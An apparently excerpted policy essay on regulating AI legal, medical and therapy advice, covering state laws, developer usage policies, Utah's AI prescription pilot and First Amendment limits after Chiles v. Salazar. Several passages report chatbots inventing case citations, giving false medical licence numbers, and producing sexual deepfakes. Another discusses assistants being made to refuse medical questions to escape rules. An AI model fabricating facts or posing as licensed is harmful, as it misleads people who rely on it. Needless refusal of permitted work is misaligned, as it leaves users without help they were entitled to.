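*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues for a much simpler form of use-based regulation, in which regulators classify applications by risk instead of relying on safety tests of models. High-risk applications, which might include medical diagnosis and legal decision-making, would require a human expert to stay involved and auditors to examine what the system produced in real use. For low-risk applications, which might include summarizing text and generating images, companies would only have to give users clear warnings and information.

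Their case against testing models rests on an experiment with 11 small and medium-sized open models. They took 160 dangerous requests and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters and punctuation. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by as much as 20. A regulator who tested only one version could therefore certify a model as safer than it is. The finding may not hold for the much stronger models that companies offer now. But it suggests that a regulator should test several versions of each request, which seems a more natural conclusion than giving up tests.

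The two tiers are practical because officials could assign an application to one without having to understand the latest model. The proposal would also cover legal work more fully than the AI Act if regulators read "legal decision-making" to include a tenant's decision about how to answer an eviction notice.

But a general-purpose assistant belongs in both tiers. The same tenant may ask it to summarize the landlord's letter, which is low-risk, and then ask whether the letter is valid, which is high-risk. If regulators put the whole assistant in the high-risk tier, human experts would have to follow an enormous number of conversations, most of them harmless. If they put it in the low-risk tier, the tenant would get only a warning, even when asking about the letter's validity. Sorting each request separately would bring back the mistakes that come with classifying text.

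Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* objects more broadly to rules based on use. It discusses how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualized fake images of real people on request. The article argues that the AI Act and similar frameworks assume a meaningful difference between what a system can do and what its users do with it. It argues that this distinction has little value if anyone can get unlawful content with a trivial request, and calls for regulators to judge models by their foreseeable harmful uses.

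The argument is convincing for fake sexual images of real people, which, like encouragement to self-harm, are harmful in any setting. It applies only partly to advice, because a regulator that removed a model's ability to suggest a diagnosis would in effect be restricting what the model may say. The point about foreseeability does apply, since a company that runs a popular assistant can expect people to ask it about chest pain.

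### Judging purpose by actual use

Khan and Saeed would apply a similar idea to device law. Under what they call a formalist reading, a product's purpose is whatever the manufacturer declares. That gives companies certainty but lets them escape regulation by describing influential software as merely advisory. Khan and Saeed favour a functional reading, under which the product's actual capacity to influence decisions about individual patients also counts. They limit this to software that acts on data about a particular patient and whose influence is reasonably foreseeable in the setting the maker intends.

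Khan and Saeed give the example of software that moves head scans with a suspected brain bleed to the top of a radiologist's list. The manufacturer calls it a workflow tool because it issues no diagnosis and a radiologist still reads every scan. But if the software misses a bleed, the patient may wait longer, so Khan and Saeed would treat it as a medical device. They present this as their own interpretation of an unsettled question, although such tools already carry the EU's safety mark as medical devices.

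The functional reading works well against the relabelled wellness app. If the app takes in a patient's symptoms and names a likely disease, its influence on that patient is foreseeable whatever the company calls the app. Regulators could rely on the company's instructions to its model, the app's questions and reviews from users who treat the app as a doctor.

The same reading might be too broad if applied to general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all respond to individual symptoms, and people foreseeably act on their answers. If that made each one a medical device, its developer would need an outside assessment of the whole product, and possibly another whenever retraining changed its medical answers. Khan and Saeed, however, accept that a model without a specific medical purpose will generally fall under the lighter rules for general-purpose AI.

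A company could also escape a strict rule on foreseeable use by making its assistant refuse medical questions. The assistant would then have no medical use for the rule to cover, and its users would face the same refusals as under an output restriction. Legislators who chose a context rule to avoid over-refusal could cause it anyway.

Legislators could reduce that risk by attaching duties to the use without classifying the whole assistant as a device. For example, the duties could apply once a company's records showed that more than a set number of people a month asked its assistant about symptoms. The company might then have to test those conversations with lay users, as Bean and colleagues did, publish how often people chose the right level of care, and report serious injuries that it learned about. The EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms that reach 45 million users a month.

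One way to count the people who use an assistant for health is to sort private conversations by subject, but a company that preferred not to know the number could keep poor records. A regulator could instead survey the public about where they get medical advice. Either method only needs to produce an estimate, which is much easier than deciding whether each answer is advice. A filter that misclassifies one conversation in twenty may be accurate enough to show that millions of people are asking about their symptoms, even if it is too inaccurate for blocking answers.

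## Regulating the professional who uses the system

Legislators can also place the duty on the licensed professional who uses the system. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose for a regulator to examine, but a therapist who uses one has a licence that a board can revoke. Such a rule governs what the therapist does with the model's output and leaves the output itself unrestricted.

### What therapists may hand over to AI

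Some acts that restrict offering AI therapy to the public also regulate how therapists use AI. The Illinois act allows therapists to use it for "administrative support", such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping therapy notes, using anonymized data to track clients' progress, and finding referrals. The therapist remains fully responsible for the system's output. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval.

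*Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, advises providers to list all their AI tools and classify each as administrative, supplementary or impermissible. Some tools will be hard to classify. A program that writes up a session is supplementary, but if it adds that the client sounded hopeless, it has arguably detected a mental state.

Colorado lets AI take part in a therapeutic conversation only if the therapist takes part at the same time. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, reading the transcript afterwards is not enough. Therapists may still recommend the wellness tools that the state's law exempts. The Vermont General Assembly's much shorter rule lets a professional use any AI tool that complies with federal health-privacy law, provided that the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". The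 Act does not specify whether the professional must approve each message or can approve a program once.

Suppose the person with panic attacks has a therapist who wants help from AI.

| Task for the AI | Illinois | Colorado | Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write notes from a recorded session | Yes, with written consent | Yes, with written consent | Yes, with a privacy-compliant tool |
| Draft a treatment plan | Yes, if the therapist approves it | Yes, if the therapist approves it | Yes, if the therapist approves it |
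| Treat the client's panic by chat between sessions | No | Only with the therapist present in the chat | Possibly, depending on what "reviews and approves" means |
| Judge the client's mood from their voice | No | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Illinois and Colorado require consent to AI only when someone records or transcribes a session. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Colorado also prohibits therapists from turning away a client who refuses. An Illinois therapist who types notes from memory and asks a chatbot to tidy them does not need consent under the state's clause, although confidentiality law may forbid sending the notes. Vermont's Act has no clause on consent to AI.

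Colorado and Vermont treat a breach as professional misconduct, so therapists risk their licences. Illinois relies on fines. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its limits on delegation, as written, do not apply to psychiatrists. Vermont's limits do apply to them. Vermont's AI advisory council must recommend any further rules for professionals by January 15, 2027.

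### What lawyers must check

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied its existing model ethics rules for lawyers to generative AI. To be competent, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do. To protect confidentiality, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. How thoroughly the lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is only guidance, since state courts and bars make the binding rules.

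Courts have punished lawyers who did not check AI output before filing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and filed the result without reading it, and the opposing lawyers did not notice the fabrications.

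These duties avoid the problem of separating information from advice. A lawyer must check a citation whether it appears in a general account of eviction law or in an argument about one tenant's notice. But a court can impose a fine only after somebody has found the mistake, and invented citations are unusually easy to find. A weak but plausible argument built on real cases might go unnoticed.

### Developers' terms of use

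Developers' contracts also include rules on where and how their systems may be used. From October 29, 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred customers from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

OpenAI stated that its revised usage policies did not change how its models behave, and ChatGPT went on drafting contracts for anyone who asked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Many people nevertheless took the revision for a change in the product. Novyny.LIVE's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT rules on health and legal guidance* told readers that ChatGPT would no longer give personal recommendations on health or law. CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, made a similar mistake in *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires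 professional licensing*. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interpreted the revision as an attempt to limit the company's liability.

OpenAI's October 2025 terms put the duty on the user. Taken literally, they meant that a tenant who pasted in an eviction notice and asked ChatGPT whether the notice was valid was breaking the rules, even though ChatGPT was working as designed when it answered. Oliver Roberts told Bloomberg Government that the terms would mainly hurt people who represent themselves, since they would keep asking for legal advice.

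The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on November 20 instead prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without a professional, and forbids customers to state or imply that the AI has professional credentials. The tenant no longer breaks the policy, but a start-up that sells an eviction adviser built on OpenAI's model does unless it involves a lawyer. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions clearer "requirements for high-stakes uses" but not this rewording, which is probably the most important change for people seeking advice. The terms bind OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI, so they do not prevent ChatGPT from giving advice that the start-up may not offer without a lawyer.

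A separate clause requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, law and medicine. An AI agent therefore could not file the tenant's reply in court until a person had reviewed it, but the clause does not require that person to be a lawyer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, sets requirements for using Claude to advise an individual on a specific legal matter, prepare legal documents for them, interpret their symptoms or recommend a treatment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and must hold a licence if the law requires one for that work. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce the advice.

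The policy does not cover general information that nobody has applied to the individual's circumstances. Anthropic has thus adopted the courts' distinction between information and advice. New York's original bill would have required a chatbot company to withhold advice, whereas Anthropic's business customers have to send it to a professional. If they are unsure whether an answer is advice, they can send it anyway, which takes some of the professional's time but does not deprive the client of an answer.

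It is unclear how these requirements apply to a tenant who uses Claude without a lawyer. The policy covers individuals who use Anthropic's own apps, so on a literal reading the tenant would have to find a lawyer to review the answer before reading it. Anthropic is unlikely to have intended this. Its *Usage policy update*, an earlier revision, limited the requirements to "consumer-facing" outputs and mentioned business customers only to exempt their dealings with one another. Meanwhile, Escher and colleagues found that newer Claude models are more willing to give legal advice.

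Neither company explains in its policy how it would discover that a professional had skipped the review. Each company sees the text its model produces, but the review happens afterwards in the customer's office. Either company can cut off a customer it catches, but an injured client would have to rely on other law.

### Access by verified role

A developer could instead check who the user is before releasing an answer. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes such a system for requests that may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes them. The paper's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might somebody trying to alter the virus to escape immunity.

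1. The developer defines risk categories in advance and publishes the credentials that each one requires. Everyday content requires none.
2. As the model writes, a classifier judges whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
3. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials. These come from outside the conversation, for example from a third party that has checked the user's work email address and confirmed with the employer that the user works there.
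4. The system releases the answer to a user with the right credentials and keeps a log. It stops the answer for anyone else and explains what verification they would need. If the classifier is unsure, the system lets the answer through and marks it for later review.

Step 2 is an output restriction and step 3 is a context rule, and combining them corrects a weakness of each. The system can check whether a user who types "I am a nurse" is one, which a filter that reads only text cannot do. It also requires proof of identity only when the answer is sensitive, whereas a rule based only on the user's role would require it from everyone before they could ask anything. It would also stop users from getting a forbidden answer by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces, as long as those pieces fall into a restricted category.

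Wybitul has not built the system. One version would use existing output filters, and another would train small specialist modules into the model and run the check whenever one is used. The second version is still a hypothesis for large models. Wybitul also leaves open which categories and credentials to use, and acknowledges that verification takes away some of users' privacy and could make access unequal.

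Anthropic already runs something similar. Users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. These programmes cover security and biology research, not advice to patients. In medicine, OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, asks US users for their National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies them for billing. The check controls who can use the product fully, but does not sort its answers into categories.

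Exempting verified professionals suits research on viruses better than advice, because few members of the public need advanced virology, but most people who ask about doses, eviction notices and panic attacks are not professionals. In the earlier example of a million health questions, a filter blocked 47,500 forbidden questions and another 47,500 by mistake. Suppose verified clinicians asked a tenth of the questions and the filter made mistakes equally often for everybody. Exempting them would remove 4,750 of the mistaken blocks, leaving 42,750, and would release 4,750 restricted answers to people trained to judge them. The exemption would greatly help the pharmacist checking a child's dose but not the parent asking at two in the morning.

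### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

All the rules above keep a professional between the AI and the client. Utah is testing what happens when the professional gradually withdraws. In January 2026, the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

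The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. About 190 common drugs qualify, including birth control and some psychiatric medications, but no injectables or controlled substances. The main terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

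- The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.
- Before discussing a renewal, Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain.
- Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the AI accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed. It must also report any complaint or harm to a patient that it learns of.
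- Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against the company.

Physicians check less as the pilot advances. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems, physicians review every decision afterwards, and then the reviews become monthly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says physicians check 10% of cases in the second phase. In that case, nobody would review the other 90% of renewals, even after the patient had the drug.

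The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. One or the other approved 97% of the AI's renewals. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on for clinical reasons, physicians considered it too cautious 31% of the time.

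The first physician approved 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and this is a better measure than the 97%. A second physician examined only the renewals that the first had not approved, so this second review could only raise the figure. A fairer test would also have sent the second physician a sample of the approvals. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

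At about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that users might deliberately exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

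In a letter on April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board.

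Another objection, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should have to consult the patient's existing health record. It compared the AI with ordinary renewals, which is the right comparison because a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without seeing the patient.

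Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 by approving an AI from Nolla Health that writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

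This is the most informative context rule so far, because the state gets figures on the AI's decisions before it relaxes supervision. But the figures mostly measure whether physicians agree with the AI, and do not yet show whether patients stay healthier.

### When review becomes a formality

Agreement is also hard to interpret because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion, a habit called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Because the researchers planted the wrong suggestions, the study does not measure how often radiologists err in practice, but it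 does show that a qualified reviewer can accept a wrong answer that they probably would not have given on their own. The test of 46 physicians on skin conditions, described earlier, found a similar problem with language models.

Better AI could make physicians review less carefully, because someone who has approved 200 correct renewals in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. Utah could test for this by having physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation, or by planting a few wrong recommendations in the first phase, when no renewal reaches a pharmacy without approval. If the reviewers missed most of the planted errors, the 91% would be weak evidence of the AI's accuracy.

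A law can require closer review, but that reduces access. Colorado requires the therapist to take part in the chatbot's conversation with a client, which prevents the therapist from approving it without review but also prevents the chatbot from treating anyone while the therapist is asleep or with another client. Under the looser reading of Vermont's rule, one professional could approve a program for hundreds of clients, though that approval might mean very little.

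A simpler weakness of credential checks is that people can borrow credentials. A nurse can lend a login to a relative, and anyone can look up a doctor's National Provider Identifier in a public federal registry. One borrowed login might be disastrous in virology, but someone who borrows one to get medical advice is usually the person at risk. For medical advice, a check that stops most people may therefore be good enough, just as a refusal can be worthwhile even if some users get around it.

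The largest gap in these rules is that they do not cover people who have no professional. A rule on what lawyers must check does not help a tenant who goes to court without a lawyer, and the Illinois limits on therapists do not protect someone who talks to a general-purpose assistant about panic attacks every night. If developers released advice only to verified professionals, these people would lose it. Doctors are also scarce. Medical Economics (2026) cites survey data showing that new patients in large US cities wait about 26 days on average for an appointment. Of the arrangements discussed here, only Utah's pilots are meant to serve patients without involving a clinician each time, and the plan is to do this by removing the review that the other rules depend on.

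## Free speech, false claims of a licence, and liability for harm

To protect people who have no professional to turn to, a legislature could ban chatbots from giving advice, ban them from posing as professionals, or let people sue after they are harmed. American legislators must also consider the First Amendment, because it limits laws that restrict speech and a chatbot's advice consists entirely of words.

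### The Supreme Court on talk therapy

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. In 2019 Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Those who tried risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. The law expressly allowed counselling that supports a minor's exploration of identity or assists a gender transition. Chiles asked for an injunction, but two lower courts refused because they thought the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so the state needed just a rational reason for it.

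In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against Colorado's restriction on what counsellors may say to clients. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment. The law also favoured one opinion over another, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination, because it let a counsellor help a gay client accept being gay but not help a client who wanted to change. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny.

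Under strict scrutiny, a state must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. This test generally applies to any law that restricts speech because of its content, and courts are even more hostile to laws that discriminate by viewpoint. Few laws pass the test, which lawyers call "strict in theory, but fatal in fact" (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026, *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*).

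The majority called the question before it narrow. Its ruling covers the law only as Colorado applied it to talk therapy, and Chiles herself did not object to a ban on physical techniques. The majority also kept several exceptions under which a state can regulate speech more easily:

- Fraud and defamation do not automatically trigger strict scrutiny.
- A state may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech.
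- A state may restrict speech that is bound up with unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband.
- A law may burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires can stop someone from burning a flag in protest.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that restrict speech on a subject without taking sides. She thought such a law would raise "a different and more difficult question", and that courts might not need to apply the strictest test to neutral rules about speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices.

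Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone. In her view, Colorado had banned a harmful treatment, and it should not matter that the treatment is delivered in words rather than with a scalpel. She argued that medical standards always favour some views over others. For example, she said a state must be able to discipline a dietician who tells a patient with anorexia to eat less, even though it permits the opposite advice. She feared that the ruling might make speech-based treatments "effectively unregulatable".

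### The case that a ban on advice restricts speech

Nobody could have told whether a company had broken New York's original bill without reading the chatbot's answer, which is a good sign that the bill restricted speech by its content. The majority in *Chiles* also relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), about a ban on supporting terrorist groups. That ban mostly covered conduct, but the justices treated it as a restriction on speech when the government applied it to people who wanted to give those groups expert advice, including advice on international law. (The government still won, so a demanding test is not always fatal.)

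*SCOTUS to Colorado*, by the technology trade association NetChoice, applies *Chiles* to AI and argues that legislatures can no longer defend a ban on certain AI recommendations by calling it a regulation of business conduct. It overstates its case when it lists mandatory disclosures among the threatened laws, because the *Chiles* majority kept the exception for factual disclosures. That exception should cover a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

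If strict scrutiny applied to a ban on AI legal advice, the state could probably show a compelling interest in protecting people from incompetent advisers. It would have more trouble showing that the ban was narrowly tailored, because the ban would block correct answers along with wrong ones, and a company could point to less restrictive measures, such as testing products or punishing false claims. An output restriction would therefore be harder to defend in court if context rules worked well.

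Supporters of a ban have three replies. One is that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech, because no person chose the words or meant anything by them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But the First Amendment also protects people's interest in receiving information, as Jackson acknowledges in her dissent. The tenant could claim that interest even if the software has no rights and its developer did not write the answer.

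Another reply is that licensing regulates who may practise a profession, not what anyone may say. *Chiles* gives this some support because the majority distinguished Colorado's law from traditional licensing laws, which set qualifications. A ban on unauthorized practice is much closer to those traditional laws. But the majority also held that courts must ask whether a law regulates speech "in the case at hand". A chatbot that assesses an eviction notice only produces text, so applying the ban to it could count as regulating speech.

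The historical argument for licensing is stronger in some fields than in others. Jackson traces medical licensing to 1639, but the majority noted that no state seems to have licensed counsellors before 1976 and thought that too recent to count as a tradition. The states that have restricted AI so far have done so in therapy, where the historical argument is weakest. Colorado also conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give. A state that forbids a chatbot to say what any life coach may say will have to justify treating them differently.

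The last reply seems to me the strongest. The decision in *Chiles* depended on viewpoint discrimination, and a ban on legal advice applies whether the chatbot tells the tenant to fight or to move out. Such a ban restricts content but not viewpoint, which is the kind of law Kagan distinguished. However, only one other justice joined her opinion, and even with Jackson they would be two votes short of a majority.

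The reply about viewpoint is weakest for a ban on encouraging self-harm, even though that ban has the best practical case of any output restriction. It lets a chatbot discourage suicide but not encourage it, so on its face it discriminates by viewpoint. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. A state could argue that its interest in preventing suicide is compelling and that its rule covers very little lawful speech, and I expect many judges would accept that. But legislators should still draft the rule narrowly and not assume that a good purpose is enough.

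### Two challenges that cite Chiles

Companies have already used *Chiles* to challenge laws on software, though the two challenges that Graves and colleagues describe concern rents and discrimination rather than professional advice.

New York forbids software that collects rental prices, analyses them and recommends rents to landlords. RealPage, which sells such software, sued before the *Chiles* decision. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025), RealPage calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argues that it restricts speech. After *Chiles*, RealPage told the court that laws against giving advice are content-based and require strict scrutiny. The attorney general replied that the conversion therapy at issue in *Chiles* involves conduct that is generally lawful, whereas conspiring to fix prices is not.

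A federal judge in Manhattan then blocked enforcement while the case continues, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win its speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state has asked the judge to reconsider.

This is one judge's preliminary ruling, and "marginally" is a cautious word. It still matters for AI advice because a chatbot's paragraphs look more like speech than a figure for next month's rent does. A state defending a ban on AI legal advice would also lack New York's best argument, that price-fixing is illegal, because tenants may lawfully answer an eviction notice themselves.

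The other challenge came from xAI, the maker of Grok, which sued in April 2026 over a Colorado law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as jobs, credit and housing. According to Graves and colleagues, xAI argued that the law was based on content because it covered those subjects but not protein folding or computer coding. It also argued that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it exempted systems that increase diversity.

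Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. The pause therefore does not mean that a court accepted the speech argument. In May Colorado replaced the law and removed many of the disputed provisions, which may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. LawFuel reports that the pause also covers the replacement law.

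The Colorado law was closer to a context rule than to an output restriction, so context rules can face this challenge too. If a law is based on content whenever it applies to housing but not to chemistry, then a testing requirement for legal products is also based on content. That argument seems too broad, because almost every regulation of a profession names a subject and so would count as based on content. The table gives my estimate of how well different rules would withstand such a challenge.

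| Rule | Best argument for the state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may give one opinion on a treatment but not the opposite | The rule enforces a medical standard | *Chiles* rejected this argument for talk therapy |
| Chatbots may not give legal or medical advice | The rule takes no side, and people without a licence may not do it either | It restricts speech by content, and narrower rules exist |
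| Companies may not offer AI therapy without a professional | The rule regulates who may sell a service | The service consists of speech |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | The notice is factual and uncontroversial | Few, if the notice is short |
| Hospitals must train staff before using a diagnostic program | The rule does not limit what the program may tell them | Almost none |

### False claims of a licence

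A chatbot that tells a patient it is a licensed psychiatrist makes a false claim that matters to someone seeking care. The majority in *Chiles* kept fraud as one of the exceptions to free speech protection, and courts have long denied that protection to misleading advertising. Tennessee's and Nevada's rules on what companies may claim are therefore much safer from a free speech challenge than a ban on advice. Officials can also apply these rules without having to separate information from advice, because they can look up whether a licence exists.

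In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, and rejected the argument that false statements in general have no First Amendment protection. A state ban on falsely claiming a licence should be constitutional under that precedent if it covers claims made to people who might rely on them for care or legal help. It is harder to defend if it covers a chatbot playing a surgeon in a story the user asked for.

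The wording of the claim matters too. "This chatbot holds a medical licence" is false because no state licenses chatbots. Tennessee also forbids a company to advertise that its system "is able to act as" a qualified mental health professional. That claim is partly a judgment about performance, and a company with good trial results might one day argue that it is true.

Pennsylvania is testing whether its Medical Practice Act, which is not a law about AI, applies to a chatbot company. On May 1, 2026, the state asked its Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, from "engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", as Fortune (2026) reported. Users of Character.AI talk to characters that other users have created. The site has more than 18 million characters, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a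 Doctor* (2026), and over 20 million monthly users.

The Shapiro Administration said it wanted a preliminary injunction to stop the bots from posing as licensed professionals and from providing medical advice. The first demand is much more likely to succeed, because the second would require the court to decide when a character's remarks about health become medical practice, and would invite the speech arguments made in *Chiles*. The court does not seem to have ruled on the injunction yet.

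Companies that run such sites usually argue that their characters are fiction. Tech Brew's *The chatbot who cried doctor* predicts that several state lawsuits will test this defence. Kentucky has also sued Character Technologies under consumer-protection law. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states warned the company and 12 others, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal. That warning applies even when a chatbot doesn't claim to have a licence. If the attorneys general are right, most states already have an output restriction on therapy but have not enforced it against general-purpose assistants. Tech Brew adds that Congress may find it harder to override ordinary licensing law than statutes written for AI.

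The fiction defence has some force when a user sets up a hospital drama, but little when the user steps outside the story to ask whether the doctor is real. Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania news organization, found that chatbots on five other sites gave false medical licence numbers when prompted. Because the chatbots were prompted, the test is a poor guide to how often they volunteer such claims. But a sensible patient would also ask for a licence number to check whether the doctor is real, and the false numbers these chatbots gave would add to the false reassurance.

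Even a narrow and probably constitutional rule still has to be enforced. An injunction against Character Technologies would not bind the other five sites, and a small company abroad could open a sixth. A filter that only checks whether a licence number exists would not be enough either. According to a press round-up from the Shapiro Administration, the local station WNEP reported that the Character.AI bot gave it an actual doctor's licence number, so anyone who looked it up would have found a valid licence.

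The rule should still be far easier to enforce than a ban on advice. A company could block its characters from claiming to hold a real licence, whatever licence number they give, and lose little beyond some realism in role-play. Regulators could test hundreds of sites with the same short question, as the reporters did with a few. The main drawback is that the rule doesn't cover bad advice from a chatbot that says it is a machine, and the tenant and the user with panic attacks generally know they are talking to one.

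### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability law can address bad advice from a chatbot that doesn't falsely claim to have a licence, without requiring legislators to list forbidden answers in advance. Someone who has been hurt can sue, and a court decides whether the company was careless and whether its carelessness caused the injury. The court can read the whole conversation, including the details that turned information into advice, and consider who the user was and what warnings they saw.

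Lawsuits have taken the place of licensing before. According to Jackson's dissent, many states abolished medical licensing in the mid-1800s, and malpractice suits then rose sharply. Courts held physicians liable for what they said as well as what they did.

Liability also fits better with *Chiles* than a ban does. The majority distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's law because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, a burden that leaves room for speech. But the majority was discussing professionals who have patients, and courts have been much more protective of publishers. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that a publisher was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom encyclopaedia. A chatbot company will want judges to treat its product like an encyclopaedia, while an injured user will compare it to a doctor or a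 defective machine.

Unlike the right to sue in New York's original bill, a general negligence claim does not need a definition of advice.

### The suits against OpenAI

Nippon Life, not a ChatGPT user, brought the best-known suit over AI legal advice. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 on terms that barred her from bringing it again. She later had doubts about the settlement and turned to ChatGPT. According to the complaint, as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, ChatGPT drafted a motion to undo the agreement. Dela Torre then filed 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements with its help, and later used it to bring a new lawsuit.

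Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026 (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract and practising law without a licence, among other things (Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, 2026). It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

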